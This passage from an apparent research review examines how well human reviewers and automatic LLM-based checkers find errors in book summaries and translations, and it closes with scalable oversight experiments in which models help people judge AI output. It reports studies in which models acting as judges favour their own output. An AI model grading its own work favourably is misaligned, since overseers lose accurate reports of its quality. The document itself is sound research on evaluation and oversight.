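These results come from models that made many errors, and Krishna and colleagues warn that a partial check may work less well when errors are rare. If a summary has 20 clauses and one error, a reviewer who reads a random half has a 50% chance of missing it. The reviewer's score will be 100% or 90%, although the correct score is 95%. Reading half is reasonable for ranking weak summarizers, but not for deciding whether to rely on one good summary.

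Krishna and colleagues also tried to save reviewers time by highlighting the source sentences most relevant to each clause. They altered 50 clauses, for instance by swapping names or adding a negation, and mixed them with 50 unaltered ones. Reviewers judged 93% correctly without highlights and 92% with them. Highlights from the best automatic method didn't save time overall. The median time per clause was 41 seconds without them and 48 seconds with them.

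Highlights helped reviewers at the start. For the first five clauses of a summary, the median time fell from 116 seconds to 85, and to 60 when the researchers had chosen the highlights by hand. After that, reviewers knew the story well enough to find things themselves. Almost all reviewers who answered a questionnaire said they needed to read the entire source. Highlights are also least useful for an invented claim, because no passage supports it and the reviewer has to search the rest of the text before rejecting it.

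### Readers who already know the book

Annotators can read all of a 5,000-word story, but few researchers can pay people to read whole novels. So for *FABLES*, Kim and colleagues hired people who had already read the books for pleasure. The 14 readers covered 26 books, nearly all from 2023 or early 2024, so that the models were unlikely to have seen them or their reviews in training. Five models summarized each book, and GPT-4 split the summaries into 3,158 claims.

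The reader labeled each claim as faithful, unfaithful, partly supported or impossible to verify, explained the choice, and quoted evidence where possible. The work cost $5,200 in total, or about $40 per summary and $1.65 per claim. That is cheap for a publisher checking one summary but expensive for a developer testing every new version of a model.

Only 4 of the 130 summaries were faithful in every claim. Kim and colleagues sorted 205 of the unfaithful claims by what they were about:

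| Type of claim | Share | What the summary said | What the reader said |
|---|---|---|---|
| A character's situation or a relationship | 39% | A father pressures his son to join the family business | The father bribes people to get the son his dream job |
| An event | 32% | A mother confronts the woman who sold her daughter's manuscript | She never confronts her |
| Cause and effect | 11% | A man becomes a suspect because the murders are so meticulous | He becomes a suspect because he abused his ex-girlfriend |
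| The book as a whole | 11% | The narrative is non-linear | It is largely linear |
| A character's thoughts or feelings | 7% | A writer admires her rival | Nothing in the book shows admiration |

In half of these cases, no passage directly contradicted the claim, so the reader had to infer that it was false. This also makes the verdicts hard for anyone else to check. Readers could quote evidence for every part of their reasoning only about half the time, and the quotations often made little sense to someone who didn't know the book.

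Kim and colleagues found a second reader for two of the books. The two readers of each book agreed on 91% of 115 claims, with a kappa of 0.62. The researchers also found 46 claims that appeared, in slightly different words, in both the first and the last summary a reader had checked. The reader gave the same verdict both times in every case. These readers were much more consistent than most of the translation reviewers in earlier studies, but a reader who misremembers a scene will probably give the same wrong verdict each time. Since only two books had a second reader, *FABLES* provides little evidence of how often that happened.

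The readers could mention omissions only in a general comment on each summary. They criticized 52% of the summaries by Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus for leaving out something important, and 65% to 85% of those by the other models. These figures are minimums, because readers didn't list every omission. They also criticized at least 20% of Claude 3 Opus's summaries for giving too much space to the end of the book. Yet Claude 3 Opus was the best model by the claim-level measure, with 91% of its claims faithful.

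GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo followed with 78%, GPT-3.5 Turbo with 72%, and Mixtral, an open-weight model, with 69%. The summaries date from February 2024, so this ranking is out of date. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on five kinds of material, one of them very long documents. Crowd workers rated human-written summaries 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on five-point scales for faithfulness and informativeness, although they found those by GPT-5.4 and Claude more coherent. Each rating covered a whole summary, so the study can't show what share of claims was wrong or whether that share has fallen since *FABLES*.

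Kim and colleagues also tested whether a model could replace the readers, using 723 claims about seven of the books. The readers had judged 69 of these claims unfaithful. They measured performance with F1, which combines the share of unfaithful claims detected with the share of flags that are correct, and is 1 only if both are 100%. Flagging every claim as unfaithful would score 0.17.

| What the model received with each claim | Model | F1 on unfaithful claims |
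|---|---|---|
| Nothing | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.17 |
| Five passages found by keyword search | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.25 |
| The evidence that the reader had quoted | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.26 |
| The entire book | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.39 |
| The entire book | Claude 3 Opus | 0.58 |

The readers' quotations were hardly more useful to the model than a keyword search. The readers had judged the claims from their knowledge of the whole book, and a few quoted lines didn't contain that knowledge.

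*LongNovel* (2026) tests automatic checkers more recently, using parts of 29 Chinese novels and chapters of English books, joined into texts of up to 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). On the longest texts, five commercial models had a balanced accuracy of 0.67 to 0.83. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of sound summaries passed, so guessing would score 0.5. The best model's result is uncertain by about 0.07 or 0.08 either way, because there were only 100 summaries for texts of that length.

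People had an easier task in *LongNovel* than in *FABLES*. Two annotators checked 204 summaries by comparing a faulty one with a sound one, and their agreement was 0.90. Someone who knows that one of two summaries is faulty can look for differences between them, which isn't possible with a single AI summary. Models had also been used to insert many of the errors, and summaries with minor faults counted as sound.

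### Errors that are obvious once someone points them out

People miss errors in summaries even when the source is a story that takes a few minutes to read, so the length of the source doesn't fully explain the missed errors. For *STORYSUMM*, Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues (2024) collected 32 amateur stories from Reddit and had three models summarize each one. The stories averaged 767 words and the summaries 139.

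In one story, a woman makes advances to a man, who replies that he is devoted to his husband. The husband then calls her "Karen". In the summary, the man who turned her down calls her that. Seeing the error takes no special knowledge, but two of the three groups that checked the summary accepted it.

The results depended heavily on who reviewed the summaries. In a first trial, Subbiah and colleagues asked people to label whole summaries. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, accepted 97% of them, freelancers hired through Upwork accepted 64%, and the researchers themselves accepted 45%. Someone who hired only the Mechanical Turk workers would have concluded that the models hardly ever made mistakes.

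For the main study, the researchers compared three procedures. In the first, three Upwork freelancers judged every sentence, and a summary counted as unfaithful if at least two of them rejected the same sentence. In the second, three of the researchers judged whole summaries and discussed disagreements until they agreed. In the third, GPT-4 suggested possible errors, and three other freelancers considered the suggestions before judging the summary.

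The researchers then merged the results. They accepted every error from the first two procedures and reviewed those from the third, where the freelancers had sometimes believed a bad suggestion. Under the sentence-by-sentence procedure alone, 63.5% of the summaries had counted as faithful. After merging, only 37.5% did, and the other 60 of the 96 were unfaithful.

| Procedure | Unfaithful summaries found, out of 60 | Faithful summaries wrongly rejected, out of 36 |
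|---|---|---|
| Freelancers, sentence by sentence | 35 | 0 |
| Researchers, with discussion | 43 | 0 |
| Freelancers, with GPT-4's suggestions | 50 | 15 |

The two zeros result from how the researchers scored the findings. They decided to accept everything that those two groups had found, so the groups may still have raised false alarms.

The sentence-by-sentence reviewers missed 25 of the 60 unfaithful summaries, even though most researchers would take their kappa of 0.85 as a sign of excellent labels. People who follow the same procedure can agree because they all skim over the same details. The voting rule may also have hidden some errors, since an error that only one of the three reviewers noticed didn't count. That rule protects against one person's false alarms, but it is a poor choice for finding errors that are easy to miss.

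The researchers agreed much less at first. Before they discussed the summaries, all three had given the same verdict on only 46% of them. They still found more errors than the freelancers did, but they missed 11 unfaithful summaries that the freelancers had caught.

These numbers allow a rare test of the formula for estimating what two reviewers both missed. The freelancers found 35 unfaithful summaries and the researchers 43, with 24 in common, so the formula gives an estimated total of 35 × 43 ÷ 24, or about 63. Together the two groups had found 54, which means both missed about 9. The third procedure found 6 more. The formula worked well here, probably because the two groups worked differently and so were less likely to miss the same things. There could still be errors that none of the three procedures was likely to find.

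Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, found the same problem in short news summaries. They had a model list as many possible errors as it could, then decided for themselves which were real. Of 500 summaries that earlier annotators had labeled consistent with the source, 128 contained errors. Across the whole collection, known errors rose by 31%, from 1,627 to 2,131. They removed 181 summaries in which they couldn't decide whether a suggested error was real, so the new labels cover only the clearer cases.

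Reviewers can also mark errors that aren't there, and a long source may make this worse. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), 124 crowd workers compared short highlights with the longer source descriptions. Experts then checked a small sample of the passages the workers had marked and found no error in slightly more than half. The researchers suspect that workers marked something as wrong when they couldn't quickly find it in the source. Most of the workers also failed the attention checks, so carelessness may explain some of the false errors.

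A form with only two answers forces the reviewer to treat two different findings, "I couldn't find it" and "it isn't there", as the same. The readers in *FABLES* could mark a claim as impossible to verify, and they did so for 0.4% to 4% of claims, depending on the model. People who didn't already know the book would presumably have needed that answer much more often.

### When the form has no place for the problem

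Kim, Zouhar and colleagues (2026), in *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*, tested whether reviewers' scores reflect how well the parts of a translation fit together. Nine machine systems and a human translated 23 English documents, including news, social media posts and fiction, into Korean. Korean is a demanding test because it marks formality in its grammar and often omits pronouns, so a translator has to keep track of who is speaking to whom.

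Ten professional translators judged 3,070 translated segments under three conditions. They saw each segment alone, in a document translated by a single translator or system, or in a document the researchers had combined from the work of several. Two translators judged each segment in each condition, for a total of 18,420 judgments. They used Error Span Annotation, marking errors and giving a score out of 100.

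| | Segment alone | Coherent document | Stitched document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 85.6 | 86.1 | 86.9 |
| Errors marked per segment | 2.36 | 2.31 | 2.37 |
| Major errors marked per segment | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Time per segment | 76 seconds | 61 seconds | 56 seconds |

The stitched documents scored slightly higher than the coherent ones, but the difference was well within the 3-point equivalence margin that the researchers had set in advance. Reviewers didn't mark more errors near the joins either. In both kinds of document, about 50% of the marked passages lay in the first or last fifth of a segment.

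The researchers tested whether people could tell a coherent translation from a stitched-together one. They showed three people 102 pairs of passages, with one of each kind in every pair, both translating the same six segments. When asked which passage read like the work of one consistent translator, the participants chose the coherent one 87.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Kim, Zouhar and colleagues conclude that "what is blind is the protocol, not the annotator". Annotators score each segment and mark its errors, and the document's score is the average of its segment scores. If segment 4 is formal and segment 5 is casual, each may be a good translation of its own source sentence, and an annotator who notices the change has no obvious place to record it.

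The reviewers do seem to have paid attention to the context. The scores that segments received alone explained 52% of the variation in the scores of stitched documents, but only 20% for coherent documents. This suggests that reading a coherent document changed how people judged its parts, though it didn't change the average score much.

The evidence against the form is good but incomplete, because the test with pairs both asked directly about consistency and put a coherent version next to the stitched one. The people who gave scores saw each document without its counterpart, and some of them may not have noticed what was wrong with it. To find out whether the problem was the form or the lack of a comparison, researchers could show reviewers a single document and ask whether one translator wrote all of it. If most answered correctly, the form would clearly be the problem.

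The study also covers only one language pair and one form. MQM has a category for inconsistent terminology, and reviewers who use it might record more of the differences. Stitching creates changes in tone, terms and names but can't create every error that spans several sentences, such as a single system attributing a line of dialogue to the wrong speaker.

Inconsistent tone rarely matters much for faithfulness, but readers using the same kind of form would also miss serious problems, such as inconsistent terms in a contract or misplaced emphasis in a book summary.

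### Finding out why an error got through

A client who finds an error in a text that reviewers have passed can often work out why they missed it by questioning one of them again. The client first asks the reviewer to judge the faulty sentence on its own, and does the same with a few correct sentences so that the question doesn't give the answer away. If the reviewer now rejects the faulty sentence, the original verdict probably covered too much text. If the reviewer still accepts it, the client shows them the relevant part of the source. A reviewer who then changes their mind had overlooked, forgotten or misread something. One who doesn't may be applying a different rule about what counts as faithful.

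A space for general comments during a review captures problems that reviewers notice but have nowhere else to record. Asking about these problems afterwards is less reliable, because people easily convince themselves that they saw them all along. In *FABLES*, the general comments were the only record of omissions and misplaced emphasis.

Each cause calls for a different change. When reviewers overlook errors, a second reviewer is likely to add more by using a different procedure than by repeating the first one's work. One could judge every sentence while the other investigates errors that a model suggests, and someone else could confirm what they find. When the verdict covers too much text, the client can ask about single claims. When the form is the problem, the client has to add questions about the text as a whole, because more reviewers and smaller units won't help.

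For a contract, a lawyer who already knows the deal, just as the readers in *FABLES* knew the books, could give a verdict on every clause. The form would also include questions about the draft as a whole, covering conflicts between clauses and missing terms.

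## Benchmark tests of automatic checkers

Researchers measure how reliable automatic checkers are by running them on texts in which people have already labeled or planted errors, then comparing what the checkers flag with those errors. If the labels came from reviewers, a real error that the checker finds but the reviewers missed counts as a false alarm.

### How a checker reaches a verdict

A common design for long summaries has four steps. Suppose a summary of a novel includes the sentence "After the fire, Anna forgives her brother and sells him the house."

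The checker first splits the sentence into claims: Anna forgives her brother, Anna sells him the house, and both happen after the fire. Simpler checkers treat the whole sentence as one claim. Splitting makes each judgment easier, but it can lose information that a claim depends on. If a claim uses "she" and Anna's name last appeared two paragraphs earlier in the summary, the checker may compare the claim with passages about a different woman.

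It then retrieves passages from the source. A program converts the claim and every source sentence into lists of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers. It picks the few source sentences closest to the claim and adds some of the surrounding text. This search can miss the relevant passage in a long novel, where dozens of scenes may mention the house and the sale may take place in a conversation that never uses the word "house". The program also returns passages for an invented claim, although none of them supports it.

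In the third step, a model scores how well each passage supports the claim. A scene in which Anna forgives her brother will get a high score even if she takes it back a hundred pages later, because the model is given only the retrieved passage.

Finally, the checker combines the scores. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, used this rule, treating each sentence as one claim:

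claim score = highest score that any retrieved passage gives the claim

summary score = average of the claim scores

Taking the highest score makes sense because one good passage is enough to support a claim, but it gives an unsupported claim several chances to pass. If the model wrongly accepts 5% of unsupported claims when they are checked against one passage, and its mistakes are independent, it will accept about 23% when they are checked against five. Claims that need evidence from two chapters can be wrongly rejected, since neither passage supports them alone. Averaging the claims' scores then hides a bad claim among good ones, as some human reviewers' overall verdicts seem to do.

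### Testing checkers by rewording the summary

Mujahid and colleagues tested six checkers on summaries of science fiction stories, judgments of the European Court of Human Rights and computer science papers. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o edit each summary in seven ways that should not affect its faithfulness, so a reliable checker should give each edited version about the same score as the original. GPT-4o paraphrased the summary, simplified it, replaced words with synonyms, used a smaller vocabulary, shortened it, added an unrelated sentence from the source, or rewrote statements as equivalent negatives, such as "the door was not closed" for "the door was open".

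All six checkers' scores changed to some extent. MiniCheck was the steadiest, but it had trouble with negatives, especially in the legal summaries. UniEval handled negatives badly in all three collections. AlignScore often gave much lower scores to legal summaries after GPT-4o had paraphrased, shortened or negated them. BARTScore, which estimates how likely a model is to generate the summary from the source, fell after nearly every kind of edit to the legal summaries but was fairly stable in the other two collections.

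The checkers were also less reliable on sentences that resembled many parts of the source. Good book summaries contain many such sentences. For example, a statement about how a friendship develops relates to much of the book. Retrieving more text around each passage helped in some subjects, but no checker became reliable in every subject.

These tests measure how steady a checker's scores are, which is only part of accuracy. A checker that gave every summary a score of 0.8 would pass. GPT-4o may also have introduced some real errors in its edits. Mujahid and colleagues screened the edits with a model that judges whether one text follows from another, but several of the tested checkers rely on the same kind of model.

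### Giving the checker the whole source

Newer models can read an entire book at once, so the checker can skip retrieval. *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization* (Wan, Vig and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o on eight collections of summaries that people had labeled. GPT-4o judged each summary either against all the source text together or against one document at a time. The sources averaged between about 770 and 7,600 words, and most consisted of several documents or sections. The table gives balanced accuracy, on which guessing scores 50%.

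| What GPT-4o read | How the researchers combined its verdicts | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The whole source | No combining needed | 64.1% |
| One document at a time | Highest | 63.3% |
| One document at a time | Average | 59.9% |
| One document at a time | Lowest | 57.8% |

MiniCheck, a much smaller model, also reached 63.3% when it checked each summary against one document at a time and the researchers took the highest verdict across the documents. None of these results is good enough to justify relying on a checker's verdict about a single summary.

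The researchers then changed the order of the documents. This should not affect whether a summary is faithful, but it changed accuracy by up to 7.8 percentage points. Across the five collections they tested, accuracy averaged 63.3% with the most relevant documents first, 63.1% with them last and 61.7% with them in the middle. That fits other evidence that models make less use of the middle of a long text, but the difference is small. The largest change came from a collection of only 90 news summaries, where seven changed verdicts would be enough to produce it.

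Wan and colleagues recommend checking each document separately and taking the highest score, which lowers accuracy by less than a point and keeps the order of the documents from affecting the result. This suits a set of news articles better than a novel, where the evidence for one claim may be spread over several chapters. In *FABLES*, models found many more unfaithful claims when given the entire book than when given only retrieved passages.

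GPT-4o is also an old model now. The commercial models in *LongNovel* did better on much longer texts, although the two studies used different summaries and labels.

### Comparing answers to questions

Another type of checker asks questions about both texts and compares the answers. *LongSumEval* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used this method to look for omissions as well as unsupported claims.

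To measure coverage, a model writes 6 to 12 questions about the most important points in the source, then tries to answer them from the summary alone. The coverage score is the share it can answer. To measure consistency, the model writes 4 to 10 questions about the summary and answers each one once from the source and once from the summary. The program scores the similarity of the two answers from 0 to 1 and counts anything at or below 0.6 as zero. The consistency score is the average of these results.

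A user can read the unanswered questions, which is more helpful than a score alone. But a dozen questions can't cover much of a book. Even if the 12 questions were a random sample of the important ones and the summary answered them all, it could still fail to answer about 22% of the important questions.

Comparing the answers can also go wrong. One version measures how many words the answers share. Suppose a contract summary gives the liability cap as "24 months' fees" when the contract sets it at "12 months' fees". Two of the three words match, so the similarity is 0.67 and the program accepts the wrong answer.

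Nguyen and colleagues used Kendall's tau to measure how well the scores agreed with human judgments. With the stronger of two models, tau for the consistency scores was 0.18 to 0.49 on scientific papers, depending on how the program compared answers, but only 0.03 to 0.27 on government reports. None of the consistency results for government reports was statistically significant, but the coverage result, 0.52, was. These figures appear to come from ranking 12 summarization systems, so they provide little evidence about whether the method can find the errors in one summary.

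The researchers also used the results to improve summaries. Among patent summaries with low coverage, the average coverage score rose from 0.43 to 0.79 after a model revised them. Some improvement was almost guaranteed, because the model had received the questions that the first version failed to answer and the researchers graded the revision with the same method. For scientific papers, revision raised the average coverage score from 0.53 to 0.59 but lowered consistency from 0.78 to 0.73, so filling gaps may have introduced new errors.

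### Marking errors in translations

For translations, finding the right source passage is easy, and the main question is whether models mark the same errors as professionals. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B with human annotators at Apple. The comparison used multi-paragraph web texts in 70 language pairs and data from the 2023 and 2025 rounds of WMT, the main annual machine translation competition.

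The table gives F1 scores for how well error marks matched in the 2023 data, which covered English-to-German and Chinese-to-English translation. An F1 of 1 would mean that two annotators had marked exactly the same errors.

| Type of error | Two people | Person and best model | Person and worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Major | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| Minor | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
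| Mistranslation | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Addition | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| Omission | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| Untranslated text | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The best models came close to people on major errors and mistranslations but did much worse on minor errors. For several rare categories, including untranslated text, no model matched a single human mark. People rarely agreed on these categories either, so their labels are a weak standard for judging the models.

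Specialized scoring programs also have trouble scoring good translations. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) looked at 1,409 paragraphs from 2025, using the translations that people had rated highest. The human scores had a correlation of only 0.07 with scores from CometKiwi, a widely used program, and 0.50 with those from MetricX, another such program. A checker can look accurate on a benchmark because it recognizes terrible translations, but be little help to a client whose translations are mostly good.

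On the 70 language pairs, the scores of two of the four models agreed with people's scores about as well as people's scores agreed with each other when the translation was out of English. When the translation was between two languages other than English, three of the models agreed with people better than people agreed with each other.

This doesn't prove that those models were better than people. Suppose sentences are equally likely to be right or wrong, and one reviewer judges 90% of them correctly while another only guesses. The two will agree on 50% of sentences. A checker that is right 80% of the time, with independent mistakes, will agree with the first reviewer on 74% of sentences and with the second on 50%, an average of 62%. That is more than the two people agree with each other, even though the checker is worse than the first reviewer. Something similar may have happened with the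 Hindi and Thai translations, where the two rounds of human scores barely agreed and Gemini agreed much better with one round than with the other.

Models are also bad at reporting exactly where an error is. In at least 80% of cases, the character positions they gave didn't match the words they quoted. Almaghout and colleagues corrected this by searching for the quoted words and using the first match, which can still be the wrong place if a phrase occurs twice. They also cite the 2025 competition, in which the best checkers scored 9% to 13% on locating errors and people scored 47%.

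That measure counts individual characters, so imprecise marking lowers the score. If a person marks an 8-character word and the checker marks a 40-character phrase containing it, the checker scores only 33%, although a reader would easily find the error. The scores therefore understate how useful the marks are for directing a human reviewer, but people scored much higher on the same measure.

### Stronger models and better instructions

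Newer models have closed much of this gap. For *Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Yandex had three expert linguists independently mark errors in 600 English-to-Russian translations. They compared each checker, and one of the experts, with the other two experts.

| Who marked the errors | Experts' errors found | Marks that matched an expert's | Experts' major errors found |
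|---|---|---|---|
| Third expert | 47% | 44% | 65% |
| Annotators from the WMT competition | 12% | 62% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 with an older prompt | 25% | 43% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 with a new prompt | 52% | 46% | 75% |
| GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro combined | 60% | 46% | 82% |

The new prompt doubled the share of errors that GPT-5.4 found. It included brief instructions and two examples that several experts had marked together. Using examples from the competition's annotations gave slightly worse results than using no examples, probably because those annotators had missed so many errors. A poor result can therefore be partly due to the prompt, and Almaghout and colleagues tried only one prompt per annotation scheme.

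The researchers developed their prompt using the same 600 translations, which probably makes the results in the table somewhat better than they would be on new texts. But the combined checker matched the standard annotations better than a second human annotator did for English to German and Chinese to English.

On three language pairs from the 2025 competition, most of the combined checker's marks didn't match any annotator's mark. For English to Italian, only 10.5% of the checker's marks matched an annotator's, compared with 20% of a second annotator's marks. Some of the unmatched marks may be real errors, since *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) found that competition annotators had marked only 21% of the errors that skilled translators found. The checker seems good when judged against the experts' labels but seems to raise mostly false alarms when judged against the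 competition's, so someone would have to read a sample of the unmatched marks to find out which is right.

Cost is a strong argument for using checkers. Popov and colleagues estimate that marking 10,000 segments costs $85 with GPT-5.4, $1,720 with the three models combined, and about $48,900 with one expert.

The 2026 competition should provide newer figures, but the organizers hadn't yet published results for automatic evaluation when Garland and Berger (2026) described their entry in *Pterodactyl* in November. One task is to identify segments with no errors, which matters most to clients who want to know what they can safely leave unread. Garland and Berger's checker asks GPT-5.4 for a score without asking it to find specific errors, and treats segments above a threshold as clean. The checker in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) looks for errors and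 treats a segment as clean if it finds none. It omits some inconsistencies from its list of marked errors because they involve several separate places in the text, so the format hides some of the same problems as human reviewers' forms.

### Mistakes that the writer and checker share

Benchmarks usually test checkers on errors made by a variety of systems. In practice, the same model may write a text and check it. If the model misinterpreted an idiom while translating, it will probably misinterpret it again while checking. Suppose a checker catches 80% of errors in a benchmark, but 30 of the 100 errors in a particular translation come from misinterpretations that it shares. If it misses those 30 and catches 80% of the other 70, it will catch about 56 errors, rather than the 80 expected from its benchmark score.

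Using a model from another company helps only if the two models make different mistakes. In the Apple study, about 60% of the translations into Egyptian Arabic were in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety used across the Arab world. Human annotators scored these zero. All four models, each from a different developer, generally gave them high scores, even though the instructions said to give zero to a translation in the wrong variety.

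Kanojia and colleagues found a similar problem when they used automatic scores to select the best of many candidate translations. A language detector flagged 154 of the 3,277 selected documents as in the wrong language, although nine of these were correct Indonesian that it had mistaken for Malay. Of 198 documents that should have been in Kazakh, 51 were in Russian. The researchers then favored candidates that resembled the others, but the detector still flagged 87 documents. When several systems had used the same wrong language, the similarity of their translations counted in their favor.

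The Yandex results also suggest that combining different models has only a modest benefit. GPT-5.4 alone had an F1 score of 48.7 out of 100 for marking errors. Combining three runs of a single model raised this to 50.8, and combining three different models raised it to 52.1. The newest models may also make mistakes. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested those two models and four others on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees, although the tests measured general work quality, not the ability to check other texts.

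Some models also favor their own output, which is a separate problem from being prone to the same mistakes. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that Jinming Yang and colleagues studied 20 models and found that more capable models were no less biased towards their own output, and sometimes more biased.

*Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) also found a systematic bias when models judged their own summaries. A client can reduce the risk of this bias by hiding which model wrote the text and using a different model to check it. These steps don't show how many shared mistakes remain. To estimate that, a person has to read some of the sentences that the checker accepted.

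### Correcting a checker's count

The number of sentences a checker flags can be very different from the number of errors. It includes false alarms and leaves out missed errors, and the two rarely cancel out. If the detection and false alarm rates are known, a simple equation corrects the count. Let E be the number of sentences with errors:

flagged sentences = detection rate × E + false alarm rate × (all sentences − E)

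Suppose a checker flags 500 of 10,000 sentences, catches half of the real errors and wrongly flags 3% of correct sentences:

500 = 0.5 × E + 0.03 × (10,000 − E)

E = (500 − 300) ÷ (0.5 − 0.03), which is about 426

About 213 of the flagged sentences contain errors, and 287 are false alarms. The 9,500 sentences that the checker didn't flag contain another 213 errors.

The estimated number of errors depends heavily on the false alarm rate. The estimate is 625 errors if the rate is 2%, but 217 if it is 4%. At 5%, false alarms could explain every flag. A rate from a benchmark is too uncertain for this calculation, since a different kind of text or a stricter reviewer could easily change it by one or two percentage points.

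It is better to measure both rates on the text itself. A reviewer reads 1,000 sentences picked at random, without seeing the checker's verdicts, and gets these results:

| | Error | No error |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 21 | 29 |
| Not flagged | 21 | 929 |

The detection rate is 21 ÷ 42, or 50%, and the false alarm rate is 29 ÷ 958, or 3%. With unrounded rates, the equation gives 420 errors. Because the sample comes from the same writer and text, the detection rate also reflects any mistakes that the writer and checker share, if the reviewer recognizes them.

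Prediction-powered inference is a more general way of combining many automatic verdicts with a few human ones. It starts from the checker's result for the whole text and uses the sample to correct it:

estimated share of errors = share flagged in the whole text + (missed errors − false alarms in the sample) ÷ sentences in the sample

Here that is 5% + (21 − 29) ÷ 1,000 = 4.2%, or 420 errors again. An inaccurate checker makes the estimate less precise, but doesn't systematically push it up or down.

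The formula above can even be less precise than ignoring the checker. The reviewer found 42 errors in 1,000 sentences, which gives an estimate of 420 for the whole text, with a 95% margin of about 120 either way. The formula's margin is about 130, because this checker makes so many mistakes that correcting for them adds more uncertainty than its verdicts remove. A refined version gives less weight to an unreliable checker. For simple flags, this amounts to estimating the errors in flagged and unflagged sentences separately and adding them (500 × 21 ÷ 50 + 9,500 × 21 ÷ 950), which reduces the margin to about 105. With a checker that caught 90% of errors and wrongly flagged 1% of correct sentences, even the basic formula would have a margin of about 70.

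All these estimates treat the reviewer's verdicts as correct. If the reviewer overlooks a third of the errors, the estimate will be about a third too low, no matter how good the checker is.

A corrected count can help a client decide whether a translation needs a full revision, but it doesn't show where the missed errors are. If someone reads all 500 flagged sentences and fixes every real error among them, about 210 errors will remain in the 9,500 unread sentences.

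## Experiments in which AI helps people check AI output

In scalable oversight experiments, a person makes the final judgment with a model's help, and researchers measure whether people judge better with the help than without it. Most of these experiments use sources of no more than a few thousand words, because the researchers have to know the right answers, but one of the earliest used whole novels.

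### Checking a summary step by step

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 to summarize novels in small steps, so that the people training it didn't have to read whole books. A program cut each book into about 200 passages of around 450 words. The model summarized every passage, then summarized groups of 10 to 13 of those summaries, and so on until one summary was left. For most books this took four rounds. Researchers call this approach decomposition.

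People trained the model by writing summaries for it to imitate and by choosing the better of two it had written. Reading a passage took them about 2.5 minutes, and comparing two summaries of it took another 1.5. In later rounds they compared each summary only with the shorter summaries it was based on. People who read whole books for the project took more than 12 hours per book.

For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's. More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, as some human summaries did, but on average the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones. Summaries of whole books also scored lower than summaries from any single step, because the final summary contains the errors of every step before it.

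The build-up is easy to calculate if a statement has the same chance of staying correct at every step and later steps never repair a mistake:

share still correct = (share correct after one step)^(number of steps)

If each step keeps 98% of statements correct, 94% are still correct after three steps and 92% after four. If each step keeps 95% correct, only 81% are still correct after four. These percentages are illustrative, but the way errors compound limits what a reviewer can conclude from a sample. Suppose a reviewer checks 60 random statements from the intermediate summaries, each against the text it was based on, and finds no errors. By the rule of three, up to 5% of such statements could still be wrong, so up to 19% of statements that have gone through four steps could be wrong.

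Decomposition doesn't reduce the total reading much. Checking all 200 first-level summaries at four minutes each would take about 13 hours, roughly as long as Wu and colleagues' readers spent on a book. But it lets several people share the work, and it lets a reviewer trace a single claim back through the levels. With the length limits Wu and colleagues used, tracing a claim means reading at most about 3,600 words, which takes about 15 minutes. Tracing works for an isolated fact but not for an omission, which leaves no claim to trace.

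Checking each step also misses errors that no single step reveals. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the model saw only the passage and wrote "her hand in marriage". A reviewer who saw only the passage could easily accept that reading. Wu and colleagues also describe love or resentment that builds up through details too minor for a chapter summary. Every step can then be reasonable while the final summary omits a main theme of the book.

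Wu and colleagues thought letting people consult the original text in later rounds might have helped. They didn't try it, partly because their model could take in only about 1,500 words at a time. Models that can read an entire book remove that obstacle, but someone still has to notice when a summary that is accurate for the part it covers needs checking against the rest of the book.

### Critiques of summaries and code

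Another approach is to have a model point out possible errors and let the reviewer decide which are real. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) tested this on summaries of one aspect of a passage, such as its setting. One summary said that a story took place in a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the kingdom was in a video game.

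The researchers asked reviewers to write as many criticisms of each summary as they could. The summarized passages were roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words long. Some reviewers also saw up to eight suggestions from a model and could adopt any of them with a click. With suggestions, reviewers made about 50% more criticisms in about the same time. The share of model-written summaries in which they found at least one flaw rose from 54% to 78%.

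Criticisms about missing content increased the most, which is encouraging because omissions are easy to overlook. Most of the additional flaws were minor, though reviewers also found more major and critical ones.

Reviewers might have made more criticisms only because they accepted bad suggestions. To test this, the researchers had people write misleading summaries, each with a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot. These writers then judged which of the reviewers' criticisms were valid.

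| | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate flaws found | 27% | 45% |
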